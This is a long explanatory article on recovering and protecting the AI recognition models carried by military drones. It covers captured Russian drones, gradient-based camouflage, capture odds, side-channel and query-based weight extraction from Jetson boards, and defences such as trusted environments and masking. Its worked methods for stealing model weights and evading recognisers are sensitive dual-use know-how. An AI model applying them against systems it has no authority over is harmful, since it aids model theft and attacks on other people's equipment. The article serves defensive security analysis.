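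Russia also recovers Ukrainian drones, though its specialists seem to publish much less about what they find. In spring 2025 a video on Russian social media warned that some Ukrainian drones carried malicious software that could damage a computer connected to them. If the warning was accurate, Ukraine expected Russian technicians to connect captured drones to their computers. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Some of the drones used there may have come down intact.

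### What the weights are worth to a captor

None of these accounts documents anyone copying the weights from a captured weapon and then using them. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because an army that announced a weakness in the enemy's recogniser would prompt the enemy to replace the model, and so lose the advantage. Copying the weights would take little extra work for examiners who could already read the code, since both are normally on the same storage. The smallest standard YOLOv5 model has about 1.9 million weights, which take up some four megabytes at two bytes each.

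The captor does not need to understand these numbers to use them. It can buy the same Jetson module, load the files and feed in pictures. Some software converts a model into a form that runs only on one type of processor, but this is a small obstacle when that processor sells for a few hundred dollars.

A captured recogniser is mainly useful for the camouflage tests described earlier, which also work for decoys. An army can build a plywood launcher and adjust it until the model scores it as highly as a real one. The recogniser is less useful as a weapon, because its owner trained it to find the captor's equipment. A model trained to find Ukrainian petrol stations, for example, doesn't help Ukraine find Russian targets. A model trained to find vehicles may help, because both armies drive some of the same Soviet-designed ones.

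With the weights, an enemy can also calculate a disguise instead of finding one by trial and error. The recogniser's score s depends on the brightness xᵢ of each pixel in the picture. The calculation engineers use in training also gives ∂s/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score rises as pixel i gets brighter. The enemy slightly darkens each pixel where this rate is positive and slightly brightens each one where it is negative. If the picture has 10,000 pixels and each change lowers the score by 0.001, the total drop is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 points. In the mine-hunting example, two points separated a mine from a rock. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1.

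Doing this outdoors is harder, because the enemy can change the vehicle but not the image the drone processes. A painted pattern has to work from many angles and distances and in changing light, so designers calculate its average effect over thousands of simulated views. In 2019 Simen Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium produced a printed square about 40 centimetres wide that could hide a person from YOLOv2, an earlier model in the same family as the one the V2U reportedly uses. The person had to hold the square in front of their body, facing the camera. Printed colours would have little effect on a heat-sensing camera.

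Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have tried a simpler method, propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. They needed to know only that the drones were looking for such tanks, which they could have learned from the code or from the attacks themselves. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Russia was already using V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. Tom's Hardware does not mention any test of the sheeting against a recovered model.

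### One model on a hundred vehicles

Suppose an army loads the same recogniser on 100 vehicles, and each has a 1 per cent chance of falling into enemy hands intact while that model is in service. Each vehicle escapes this with a probability of 0.99. If the losses are independent, all 100 escape with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one intact capture is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

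where p is the risk per vehicle and n is the number of vehicles. The result changes quickly with both.

| Risk per vehicle | 10 vehicles | 100 vehicles | 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost certain |

To keep the chance of losing any of 100 vehicles below 5 per cent, the army would have to cut the risk for each one to about 1 in 2,000. Real losses are not fully independent, since one jammer may bring down six drones in an afternoon and then none may fall for a month. For the same average risk, such clustering makes it less likely that any vehicle is lost but more likely that several are lost at once.

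Cheap attack drones are used in such numbers that some will almost certainly be captured intact. Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day. If 1 per cent of them failed to explode and landed in recoverable condition, Ukraine would have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one intact within ten days, even at the lower figure. Bondar cites about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025 alone, of which 1 per cent would be about 22 drones.

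Identical copies of a recogniser calculate the same score for the same picture, so an enemy needs to capture only one. A net that hides a launcher from that copy also hides it from the others under the same conditions. The army then has to replace the model on every vehicle, and the replacement may share the weakness if engineers merely continue training from the old weights. The army may also not know that it needs a replacement. Iran put its captured drone on display, but an enemy who wanted to exploit a recogniser would keep the capture secret, and the owner would know only which drones were missing.

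Replacing the model often, as in AMMO, limits the damage from a capture but does not prevent captures. If the army above changed its model ten times in the same period, and the risk of capture stayed constant, each version would have only about a 10 per cent chance of being captured. The chance of losing at least one version would still be 63 per cent.

### Different models on different vehicles

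Giving vehicles different models limits how many of them one capture exposes, though it does not make capture less likely. With one shared model, there is a 63 per cent chance that all 100 vehicles are exposed, so the average number exposed is 63. With ten models on ten vehicles each, the average is about 10, and with 100 separate models it is one.

These averages are based on the overly optimistic assumption that an attack designed for one model won't work on another. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training pictures. If a pattern designed for the captured model also worked on 40 per cent of the rest, the capture of one vehicle would put about 40 of the other 99 at risk. Models that differ only in their random starting values probably share more weaknesses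 than models with different designs and data.

Using different models also does little to protect secrets in the training data. If all 100 models learned from the same Secret photographs, the enemy still has a 63 per cent chance of obtaining weights trained on them, and a second capture gives it a different model to search. Engineers could train each model on a separate part of the collection so that a captured drone exposes only that part, but dividing 5,000 photographs among 100 models leaves 50 each, far too few for good accuracy.

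Every model also needs its own test, so testing 100 models on 50 practice targets each would take 5,000 trials. A commander would then have to remember which drones are weak against which vehicles. Ten versions therefore look more practical than 100.

Units may end up with different recognition models without anyone planning it. Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E, with versions for airbases, headquarters and troops in the field, that retrains recognisers on a unit's own drone footage. If units used it separately, their models would gradually diverge. Bondar does not say how many units have it, and by August 2025 observers of the Russian industry were describing Kronshtadt as close to bankruptcy.

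## Laboratory extraction of model weights from small computers

Ukrainian investigators could read the software on captured Jetson modules because its makers had not encrypted it. An army can encrypt its software, but a running model can still reveal information about its weights. The processor must multiply each camera picture by the decrypted weights, and its circuits emit faint electromagnetic signals that depend on the numbers being multiplied. Since 2019 researchers have calculated weights from such signals, most recently on the family of Jetson boards that Russia puts in its drones.

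### What the attacker holds

Model extraction means obtaining a model's weights, or a working copy of the model, without the owner's permission. The method depends on whether the attacker can only query the model, has a file that contains the weights, or has a running chip whose weights nobody can read directly.

Answers alone can be enough to copy a simple model. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models that ran as online services at Amazon and BigML. Some of these models multiplied each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, added a constant b and converted the total into a probability p. Anyone who knows p can reverse the conversion:

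ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each answer gives the attacker one equation, so the attacker needs only as many answers as there are unknown numbers. A model that recognised handwritten digits had 650 unknown numbers, and the researchers copied it with 650 queries.

A large neural network has many layers between the question and the answer, so the equations are much harder to solve. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues nevertheless recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models for less than $20 in fees. In the smaller model, that layer turns a list of 1,024 numbers into scores for tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so every set of scores is a combination of the same 1,024 basic patterns. From these patterns the researchers worked out the layer's size and, apart from a mathematical ambiguity, its weights. The method does not recover the layers underneath.

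The captor of a drone can query its model without the limits that an online service can impose. Each answer may give less information, though, if the drone only steers towards an object and does not report a score. The usual solution is to train a substitute on the drone's answers, much as engineers distil a small model from a large one. The substitute will agree with the original on most pictures but may not make the same mistakes, which are what the captor most wants to know. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) suggests that combining physical measurements with a model's answers may make extraction easier, and *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents a method that combines the two.

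An attacker who has a readable model file does not need these techniques. In a survey published in 2021, Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular phone apps from American and Chinese stores and found machine learning in 1,468 of them. Of these, 41 per cent did not protect their models, so anyone could copy them from the app's package. The researchers also obtained the models from 66 per cent of the apps that did use some protection, using simple techniques to examine each app while it ran, when it had to decrypt the model to use it.

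In *SoK*, a review of model extraction from phones and similar devices, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested well-known research projects on real models. They considered whether the results could be reproduced, how much computing and electrical power the methods needed, and what obstacles stood in the way of wide use. An army therefore cannot assume that a defence from a research paper will work on a small battery-powered board.

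### Why the signal depends on the weight

A processor stores numbers as bits, each either 0 or 1. When a bit changes, transistors switch and a tiny current flows, which produces a magnetic field around the chip. A step that changes six bits produces a slightly stronger pulse than one that changes two. Security researchers call this kind of unintended physical information a side channel, and they have used side channels since the 1990s to recover secret keys from smartcards.

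Side-channel attacks can recover a model's weights as well as secret keys. In *SCA Strikes Back*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues describe feeding known random inputs to networks on small devices and recovering the layers, the number of units in each and the weights. Their 2019 experiments used microcontrollers, simple chips that do roughly one calculation at a time.

Suppose such a chip multiplies a known input x by a secret weight w, and the pulse is stronger when the product has more 1s in binary. The attacker knows only that w is 1, 3, 5 or 7. The last row of this invented example shows the pulses from five runs, in arbitrary units, and the other rows show how many 1s the product would have for each possible w.

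| | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 7 | x = 11 | Correlation with the pulses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess w = 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Guess w = 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Guess w = 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | −0.41 |
| Guess w = 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.32 |
| Measured pulse | 5.6 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 5.3 | |

If w is 3 and x is 5, for example, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, which has four 1s. The last column shows how closely each row of predictions rises and falls with the pulses:

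r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

Here hᵢ is the prediction for run i, mᵢ is the measured pulse, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages. An r of 1 means the predictions and measurements rise and fall in exact proportion, and an r near 0 means they are unrelated. The attacker does not need to know how much signal a single bit adds, because r does not depend on the units. The guess of 3 stands out even though the measurements are noisy.

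A guess of 6 would score exactly as well as a guess of 3, because doubling a binary number only adds a 0 at the end. To separate such guesses, attackers can predict how many bits change when the chip overwrites one number with the next. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on neural networks, that this can give better results.

A recogniser has millions of weights, but an attacker can often guess them one at a time. Most image recognisers use kernels, small grids of weights that slide across the picture. At each position of a three-by-three kernel, the chip multiplies nine pixel values by nine weights and adds up the products in steps:

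s₁ = w₁x₁, s₂ = s₁ + w₂x₂, … , s₉ = s₈ + w₉x₉

Once the attacker knows w₁, they can calculate s₁ for every run and then guess w₂ separately from the remaining weights. If each weight has about 35,000 possible values, the whole kernel takes 9 × 35,000 = 315,000 guesses. Guessing all nine weights at once would take 35,000⁹, or about 10⁴¹, guesses.

The attacker still needs many runs because the chip does much other work at the same time. The correct guess might have a correlation of only 0.002. Wrong guesses also show chance correlations, typically about 1/√n after n runs. After a million runs that is 0.001, so the correct guess would not stand out among 35,000 others. After 20 million runs it is about 0.0002, and the correct guess is clearly distinguishable.

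### BarraCUDA

Graphics processors are difficult targets because they run hundreds of threads, or streams of calculation, in parallel, and the timing varies from run to run. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) write in *BarraCUDA* that previous attacks on these processors had recovered only a network's design. They extracted weights from two NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

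The researchers removed the boards' heat sinks, cooled the chips with a fan, held a small magnetic probe close by and recorded the signal 10 billion times a second. They targeted EfficientNet-B0, a public image-recognition design with about 5.3 million weights. They first studied a network whose weights they controlled, to find out when each weight's signal appeared.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
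|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Numbers recovered | 9,564, from the first two layers | 316, from the first layer |
| Most recordings needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The 9,564 numbers are less than 0.2 per cent of the network. The recordings do not have to be repeated for each weight, so most of the remaining work is calculation. At six minutes per weight, 5.3 million weights would take about 60 years on one computer, or 22 days on 1,000. The smallest standard YOLOv5 model, with 1.9 million weights, would take 22 years on one computer, or eight days on 1,000. Horvath and colleagues considered a full extraction beyond their own computing resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state. These estimates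 support that view, provided that the method works as well in later layers.

Extracting 8-bit weights may be difficult beyond the first layer. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, but the Orin Nano sums as many as four products before it stores a result. In the first layer of the test network, which took single-channel pictures, each stored result depended on one weight. From the second layer onwards it depends on four, so the attacker has to test 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Inputs that are zero in three of the four positions would remove this problem, but an attacker directly controls only the inputs to the first layer. Later layers receive many zeros because networks commonly replace negative numbers with zero, so an attacker could make many more recordings and keep only the useful ones. The researchers did not test this.

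They also assumed that the attacker knew the network's design, had a working device, and could observe many runs with known inputs. They used random weights on the Jetson Nano, whereas many weights in a trained network are close to zero, which could make them harder to recover.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to their devices, which an army can't do for drones it sends over enemy lines.

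### Kraken

BarraCUDA attacked the processor's general-purpose cores. Large models mostly run on Tensor Cores, special circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so each weight's signal is mixed with more noise. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), by a partly overlapping team, attacked these circuits on the Jetson Orin Nano.

The researchers exploited the same parallelism that makes the signal noisy. Threads run in groups of 32, and in their network each group multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs at about the same moment. BarraCUDA had predicted the signal from a single thread. The new method predicts the sum of all the bit changes that depend on one weight, which matches the measured signal more closely. A kernel also reuses the same weights at its next position, so the researchers could combine pulses from different moments in one recording.

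The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. Their paper gives averages of both 100,000 and 300,000 recordings per weight, and one weight took only about 10,000 after they combined three pulses. They contrast this with the millions that BarraCUDA needed. The comparison is fair for the Jetson Nano, but the BarraCUDA team also averaged about 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano. More importantly, the attack worked on busier circuits, with the chip running at 920 megahertz instead of 625. It still needed chosen inputs, three-quarters of which were zero.

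Horvath and colleagues also point out that an attacker may not need every weight. If a developer has adapted a public model with a LoRA add-on, only the add-on is secret. An army that confines its secret training to the add-on therefore leaves an enemy fewer weights to extract. For the table in the earlier example, the reduction is 128-fold.

The team also tried to recover weights using an antenna a metre away, on the other side of a pane of glass. It ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card. The researchers targeted one weight in each of three tables in the model and assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights in each table. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first out of 5,106 candidates for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The signal therefore carries some information at that distance, but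 the researchers say exploiting it is not yet practical.

Language models are also harder to attack because each stored result on that card combines eight 16-bit weights, giving 2¹²⁸ possible combinations. The researchers found a way to reduce this to about 2⁴⁴ for each weight, but the attacker would have to hold the other seven products constant. An attacker can't freely choose the inputs that are multiplied by the weights, because a language model converts each word into a fixed list of numbers.

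The distance at which an extraction method works matters little for a captured drone, because the captor can put its board on a laboratory bench. It would matter more for a computer in a command post that an enemy can approach but not touch.

### Recovering only the design

An attacker usually needs to know a network's design before calculating its weights. The design is much easier to recover than the weights, because different kinds of layers produce visibly different signals whatever numbers they process.

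Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a graphics processor's power cable. The processor finishes each step before starting the next, so the signal drops sharply between steps. The researchers trained separate networks to identify each step from the signal and estimate its size, then corrected estimates that did not fit together. They reconstructed large public designs, such as ResNet-101, from the signal of a single query. The sensor could not reveal the weights, because its signal depended on the kind of operation and not on the weights' values.

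The Jetson Nano's signals also reveal the design of the network it is running. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell 15 public image-recognition designs apart by these signals, and it was right 99 per cent of the time. The test was fairly easy because the researchers slowed the processor to 76 megahertz, less than a tenth of its top speed, and used the same board for training and testing. The classifier also cannot identify a design outside those 15.

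In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) removed that last limitation for Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs models on small devices. For each layer they considered 5,530 possible settings, generated the signal each would produce, and chose the closest match to the target's signal. On 18 public models they identified the settings with an average accuracy of 99.91 per cent. In MobileNet V2, for instance, they got one of 308 settings wrong, finding 963 units in a layer that had 965.

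The work took about three hours per layer, which comes to three and a half days for a model with 28 layers and a month for one with 242. The attacker must also be able to load other models onto the board, which the maker of a weapon could prevent. The method recovered no weights, and it could not always determine which earlier layers fed a later one.

For many drones, the captor could skip this stage because the model's design is public, as it is for the model reportedly used in the V2U. A custom design would delay an attacker, but it would contain little of what the model has learned from secret photographs.

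Researchers have also recovered the inputs of a running model. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes such an attack on the Edge TPU. In a simpler test on another chip, Horváth and colleagues used the signal to identify which handwritten digit a network was processing, with 88.6 per cent accuracy. Such attacks are of little use against a captured drone, because the captor supplies the pictures, but they could threaten a camera still in service.

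### From the laboratory to a captured drone

A captor would not have the conditions that the researchers arranged for themselves.

| | In the experiments on weights | With a captured drone |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the model | Known in advance | Often public, otherwise has to be recovered |
| Inputs | Known, and chosen for 8-bit weights | Camera pictures that the drone's software alters first |
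| Second device for practice | Available | Easy to buy for a commercial board, difficult for a custom chip |
| Time | Days of continuous running | Possibly months |
| State of the device | Working, with its heat sink removed | Possibly damaged, locked or unable to decrypt its weights |
| Size of the task | Up to 9,564 numbers in early layers | Often 2 million weights or more |

The inputs may be a bigger obstacle than they first appear, because the correlation method needs the exact numbers that reach the model. A captor can hold a picture in front of the drone's camera, but other software crops, resizes and adjusts the picture before the model receives it. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, another survey, explains that the practice stage of some attacks also requires an exact copy of the system and full knowledge of how it runs the network. Jetson hardware is easy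 to get, but the captor would also need the same version of the NVIDIA software that turns a network into instructions for the processor, because a different version might do the calculations in a different order.

Captors have more time than researchers, and they can work on several copies if an army loses many drones. Making 20 million recordings in 10 days takes about 23 runs a second. At that rate, ten captured drones with the same weights could in principle produce the recordings in one day, although small differences between the boards would make the results harder to combine.

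Errors can also accumulate. In networks that process colour pictures with three-by-three kernels, each value in the second layer depends on 27 values from the first. If those have independent errors of typical size σ, the combined error is about √27 × σ, or more than five times as large. Horváth and colleagues simulated this by adding random noise to trained networks. MobileNet needed a correlation of 0.9994 between the recovered and original weights to keep its accuracy above 77.8 per cent, but they put the best result available at the time at 0.9975. DenseNet-121, which has more layers, could stay above 80 per cent with a correlation of about 0.997, so the best methods might have been good enough for it.

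The captor may not need an accurate copy of the model. It can continue training a damaged copy on its own pictures, and Horváth and colleagues note that small errors in the weights may do little to weaken attacks that deceive the model. A rough copy might be enough for designing camouflage.

The experiments on the Jetson boards reached only the first one or two layers, which usually detect simple features such as edges and textures. These layers tend to change least when engineers fine-tune a public model on secret photographs, and engineers sometimes freeze them. An attacker would probably have to extract much more of the model before looking for traces of particular photographs in the training data.

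No public study has demonstrated extracting a complete, trained recogniser from a Jetson in this way, and no public account describes anyone doing it to a captured weapon. The experiments do show that encrypting a drone's storage does not by itself make the weights unrecoverable, even on a commercial processor with many parallel threads. The researchers assumed that the software had no flaws, but a state would probably look for one first, because it could yield the whole file at once.

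If someone extended the method to a whole model, the earlier estimate for a small recogniser suggests that extraction would take weeks and a great deal of computing power, once the captor had a working device and knew its inputs. That delay might protect a model that the army replaces every month, but the photographs used to train it may have to stay secret for many years.

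## Protecting a model on a device an enemy may capture

Encryption normally protects a message from people who don't have the recipient's key. A captured drone is the recipient, so its captor has both the encrypted weights and everything the drone uses to decrypt them. The processor needs the decrypted weights to recognise a launcher, so while it works, both those weights and the key are somewhere on the device. Engineers can make them hard to reach, but a drone that works alone has to carry them.

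Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it would not help a lone drone. The answer also comes out encrypted, so the drone would need the key to find out whether there is a launcher ahead. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes the method as often too slow for language models that must answer quickly.

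### From storage to processor

While the drone is switched off, its weights are a file on a storage chip. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption* explains how the company's Jetson boards can encrypt the whole disk, so that a captor who removes it finds only scrambled data. But a drone has no crew to type a password, so a small trusted program on the board produces the passphrase during start-up. The board will therefore unlock the disk for a captor who leaves it in place and turns on the power. Makers also have to turn encryption on, and the makers of the Russian drones examined after the Zaporizhzhia attack had not.

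Once the disk is unlocked, the security of the weights depends on the software that runs next. Verified start-up, or secure boot, prevents the captor from replacing that software. The maker records a fingerprint of its public key in the chip's fuses, tiny links that cannot be restored once burned. The chip checks the maker's digital signature on the first program before running it, and that program checks the next one. A program that the captor wrote to copy the weights has no valid signature, so the board will not run it. According to NVIDIA, the Jetson also has rollback protection, which stops a captor from installing an older, properly signed version with a known flaw. These protections do not remove flaws from the current version, so a malformed picture could still make a properly signed camera program run the captor's commands.

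An enemy who controls the device's operating system can copy a model while it is loaded in memory. *Tessera* (2026) describes an experiment on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older board, in which researchers with ordinary administrator rights found three models in memory and copied every byte of their weights. The main processor and the graphics processor on these boards share the same memory, so whoever controls one can read what the other is using. Standard memory encryption protects against someone probing the wires between chips, but the chip still decrypts the data for any software that has permission to read it. *Tessera* proposes keeping the weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypting them only inside the accelerator, the part of the chip that runs the model, in a small store that the main processor cannot read.

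Vehicles with a separate graphics card have another weak point, because the model's weights must travel to the card. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the Hermes Attack of 2021, in which researchers with physical access recovered entire models from the unencrypted traffic to the card.

A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. NVIDIA's *OP-TEE* describes the Jetson's version, which uses TrustZone, a technology from the chip designer Arm, to divide the machine into a "secure world" and a "normal world". An administrator in the normal world cannot read the secure world's memory. The recogniser could be put in the secure world, but the powerful graphics processor is normally outside it.

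### Shielding part of a network

Running a whole network on the trusted part of a main processor can make it up to 50 times slower. Designers therefore tried keeping only the most sensitive part of the network there and running the rest on the graphics processor, where a captor can read it. They assumed the exposed part would reveal little.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on five published schemes. The attacker began with a public model of the same design, copied the exposed weights into it, and continued training it on answers from the protected model. The attacker could request fewer than one answer for every 100 training pictures. The tests covered 12 cases, combining three image-recognition networks with four sets of pictures. The researchers compared each stolen copy with one made when the whole model was in the trusted part and the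 attacker had no access to its weights.

| What the trusted part holds | Accuracy of the stolen copy, relative to shielding everything | Success in identifying training pictures, relative to shielding everything |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| The last layer | 3.92× | 1.28× |
| The first four layers | 4.03× | 1.34× |
| The largest 1% of weights | 3.91× | 1.25× |
| A random 20% of layers | 3.76× | 1.16× |
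| Only the simple steps between layers, with the other weights scrambled | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| Small secret additions to a public model | 1.23× | 1.00× |
| Everything | 1.00× | 1.00× |

In one case, a copy of an unprotected network was right 96 per cent of the time. Shielding the last layer reduced this only to 88 per cent, while shielding the whole network reduced it to 20 per cent. Keeping more layers in the trusted part of the device helped, but four of the schemes would have had to do an average of 82 to 95 per cent of the arithmetic there to protect against theft as well as full shielding does.

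Zhang and colleagues blame the practice of training the whole network on private pictures before dividing it, because that training alters weights in every layer. Their method, TEESlice, divides the network before training. It leaves a public model unchanged and trains small additional layers on the private pictures, so only these layers need protection. This confines the secrets in the same way as the LoRA add-ons described earlier, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using LoRA to apply the method to large language models.

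The trusted part must also hide the numbers it sends to the graphics processor, because they would reveal what the secret layers do. It adds a random number r to each value h. If h is 7, r is 50 and the public weight is 3, the graphics processor receives 57 and returns 171. The trusted part subtracts 3 × 50 = 150, which it calculated in advance, and gets 21, which is 3 × 7. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so the total wraps round and hides h completely. Each r must be used only once, because subtracting two messages with the same r cancels it and leaves the difference between the hidden values. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* reports weaknesses in language-model schemes that depend on noise calculated in advance.

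On a desktop computer, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, compared with 2 to 8 for a fully shielded network and 103 to 495 for an unprotected one. That is fast enough for ordinary video, and the accuracy loss was negligible. Zhang and colleagues did not test it against side-channel attacks.

### Disguising the exposed weights

Later designers kept the division but disguised the weights they gave to the graphics processor. Adding fully random noise to every weight would be secure, but removing its effect would take the trusted part as much work as the original calculation. Designers therefore used disguises that take little computation to undo, such as reordering the columns of a table of weights, multiplying each column by a secret number, or changing a few entries.

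These disguises are weak because they preserve each column's direction. For example, multiplying the column (3, 4) by 2 gives (6, 8), which points the same way. Fine-tuning changes a public model only slightly, so each disguised column still points almost the same way as its public original. In a table with 768 rows, the cosine of the angle between two unrelated columns is typically only about 1/√768, or 0.04, so the right match, with a cosine near 1, is easy to find. ArrowCloak, a scheme from 2025, added a shared vector to the columns to change their directions. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reported a way to break it.

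A month later, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) described a single method that broke ArrowCloak, four other schemes and a combination of all their disguises. The method compares several disguised versions of the same weights, separates the added noise from what the versions have in common, and matches the remaining columns to the public model. The stolen copies averaged about 90 per cent accuracy across four models, compared with 91 per cent for a copy of the unprotected weights and 63 per cent for an attacker without the weights.

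Zhou and colleagues then proposed a disguise that mixes rows and columns, which on average reduced the thief's accuracy to that of someone without the weights. They tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim that it is universally secure. In their prototype, one of the 12 blocks of a small language model took about 900 milliseconds to process a text of 768 tokens, and the graphics processor accounted for less than five milliseconds of that. The full model would take about 11 seconds. Much of the delay came from moving data between the two parts, and a better prototype could shorten it.

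The alternative is to bring the accelerator into the trusted part. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a way to do this for whole language models on Arm chips. The ordinary method of switching the accelerator between the normal and secure worlds took 32 milliseconds on one chip, almost all of the 33 milliseconds available per frame of video at 30 frames a second. TZ-LLM reduces the delay by leaving routine scheduling to the normal world, so the secure world only launches the protected jobs. This seems a better route for a drone than disguised weights, because it leaves nothing sensitive in the graphics processor's exposed memory.

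### Physical attacks on server chips

Makers of data-centre processors offer larger trusted environments that can hold entire models. In 2025 three research projects showed that someone with physical access could defeat several of these environments cheaply by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and its memory. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only read the memory traffic. Battering RAM, by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also redirected it, using a device whose cost The Hacker News put at $50.

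These two attacks worked on an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the reading method to current servers with equipment costing less than $1,000, though earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. The attack works because these processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting anything. Intel had used stronger encryption in an earlier design for personal computers, but gave it up as the protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to as much as a terabyte.

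Matching repeated values works poorly on weights, because a 16-byte block of 8-bit weights has 2¹²⁸ possible values. The researchers instead targeted keys, which a processor handles in short, predictable pieces. They extracted the key that signs attestations from an Intel machine that counted as fully trusted. An attestation is a signed statement, sent to a distant computer, that identifies the software a machine is running and certifies that the trusted environment protects it. With the stolen key they could forge attestations, and they ran work on an NVIDIA graphics processor without protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. They also extracted signing keys from a protected program on a recent AMD processor.

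SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, a software update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that NVIDIA had acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement.

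The attack applies most directly to a server in a command vehicle. A Jetson uses a different trusted environment, and its memory chips are soldered to the module, which makes an interposer harder to fit. But Chuang and colleagues describe a remedy that requires checking that the processor is in a known and secure building, which isn't possible for equipment that goes to the front.

### Masking the arithmetic

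Trusted environments also do not stop the chip from emitting electromagnetic signals, which the BarraCUDA and Kraken experiments used to recover weights. Masking makes those signals depend on random numbers the attacker doesn't know. The chip splits each input into two random shares that add up to the true value, processes them separately, and combines the results at the end.

In the earlier example, a chip multiplied the input 5 by the secret weight 3. Suppose it counts modulo 16, so that 16 wraps round to 0, and splits 5 into the shares 11 and 10, which add up to 21 and wrap to 5. The chip calculates 3 × 11, which wraps to 1, and 3 × 10, which wraps to 14. Their sum is 15, the right answer. On the next run it might split 5 into 2 and 3, and get 6 and 9. The pulses vary from run to run even though the input is the same, so the attacker's prediction of four 1s no longer matches any single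 step.

An attacker can still combine the signals from both shares. By a standard rough estimate, if the unmasked signal has a correlation of ρ with the correct guess, the combined signal has a correlation of about ρ², and the number of recordings needed grows by a factor of about 1/ρ². With ρ at 0.002, as in the earlier example, the factor is 250,000, so ten days of recording would become almost 7,000 years. Real chips often give less protection than this. If one share overwrites the other in the same register, the signal may depend on both at once. A captor who can disable the random-number generator removes the protection entirely.

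Splitting works well for multiplication and addition, but networks also need steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The sign of a number cannot be read from either share alone, so these steps need extra circuits. *MaskedNet* (2019), an early masked design, raised the time for one answer from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles, about 2.3 times as many. That would slow a recogniser with a top speed of 30 frames a second to 13. The design used a less demanding method to protect the sign, which leaked after about 40,000 recordings in the researchers' low-noise test. *BoMaNet* (2020) masked every step, and recommends this for critical uses such as defence.

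Later work has reduced the overhead of protection. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) describes a design that was about as fast as earlier protected versions but needed 34 per cent fewer storage elements and 43 per cent fewer logic tables. The design passed tests with up to a million recordings, far fewer than the 20 million BarraCUDA used on one board. A separate method that hides only timing differences added 2.8 to 11 per cent to the running time of one large layer.

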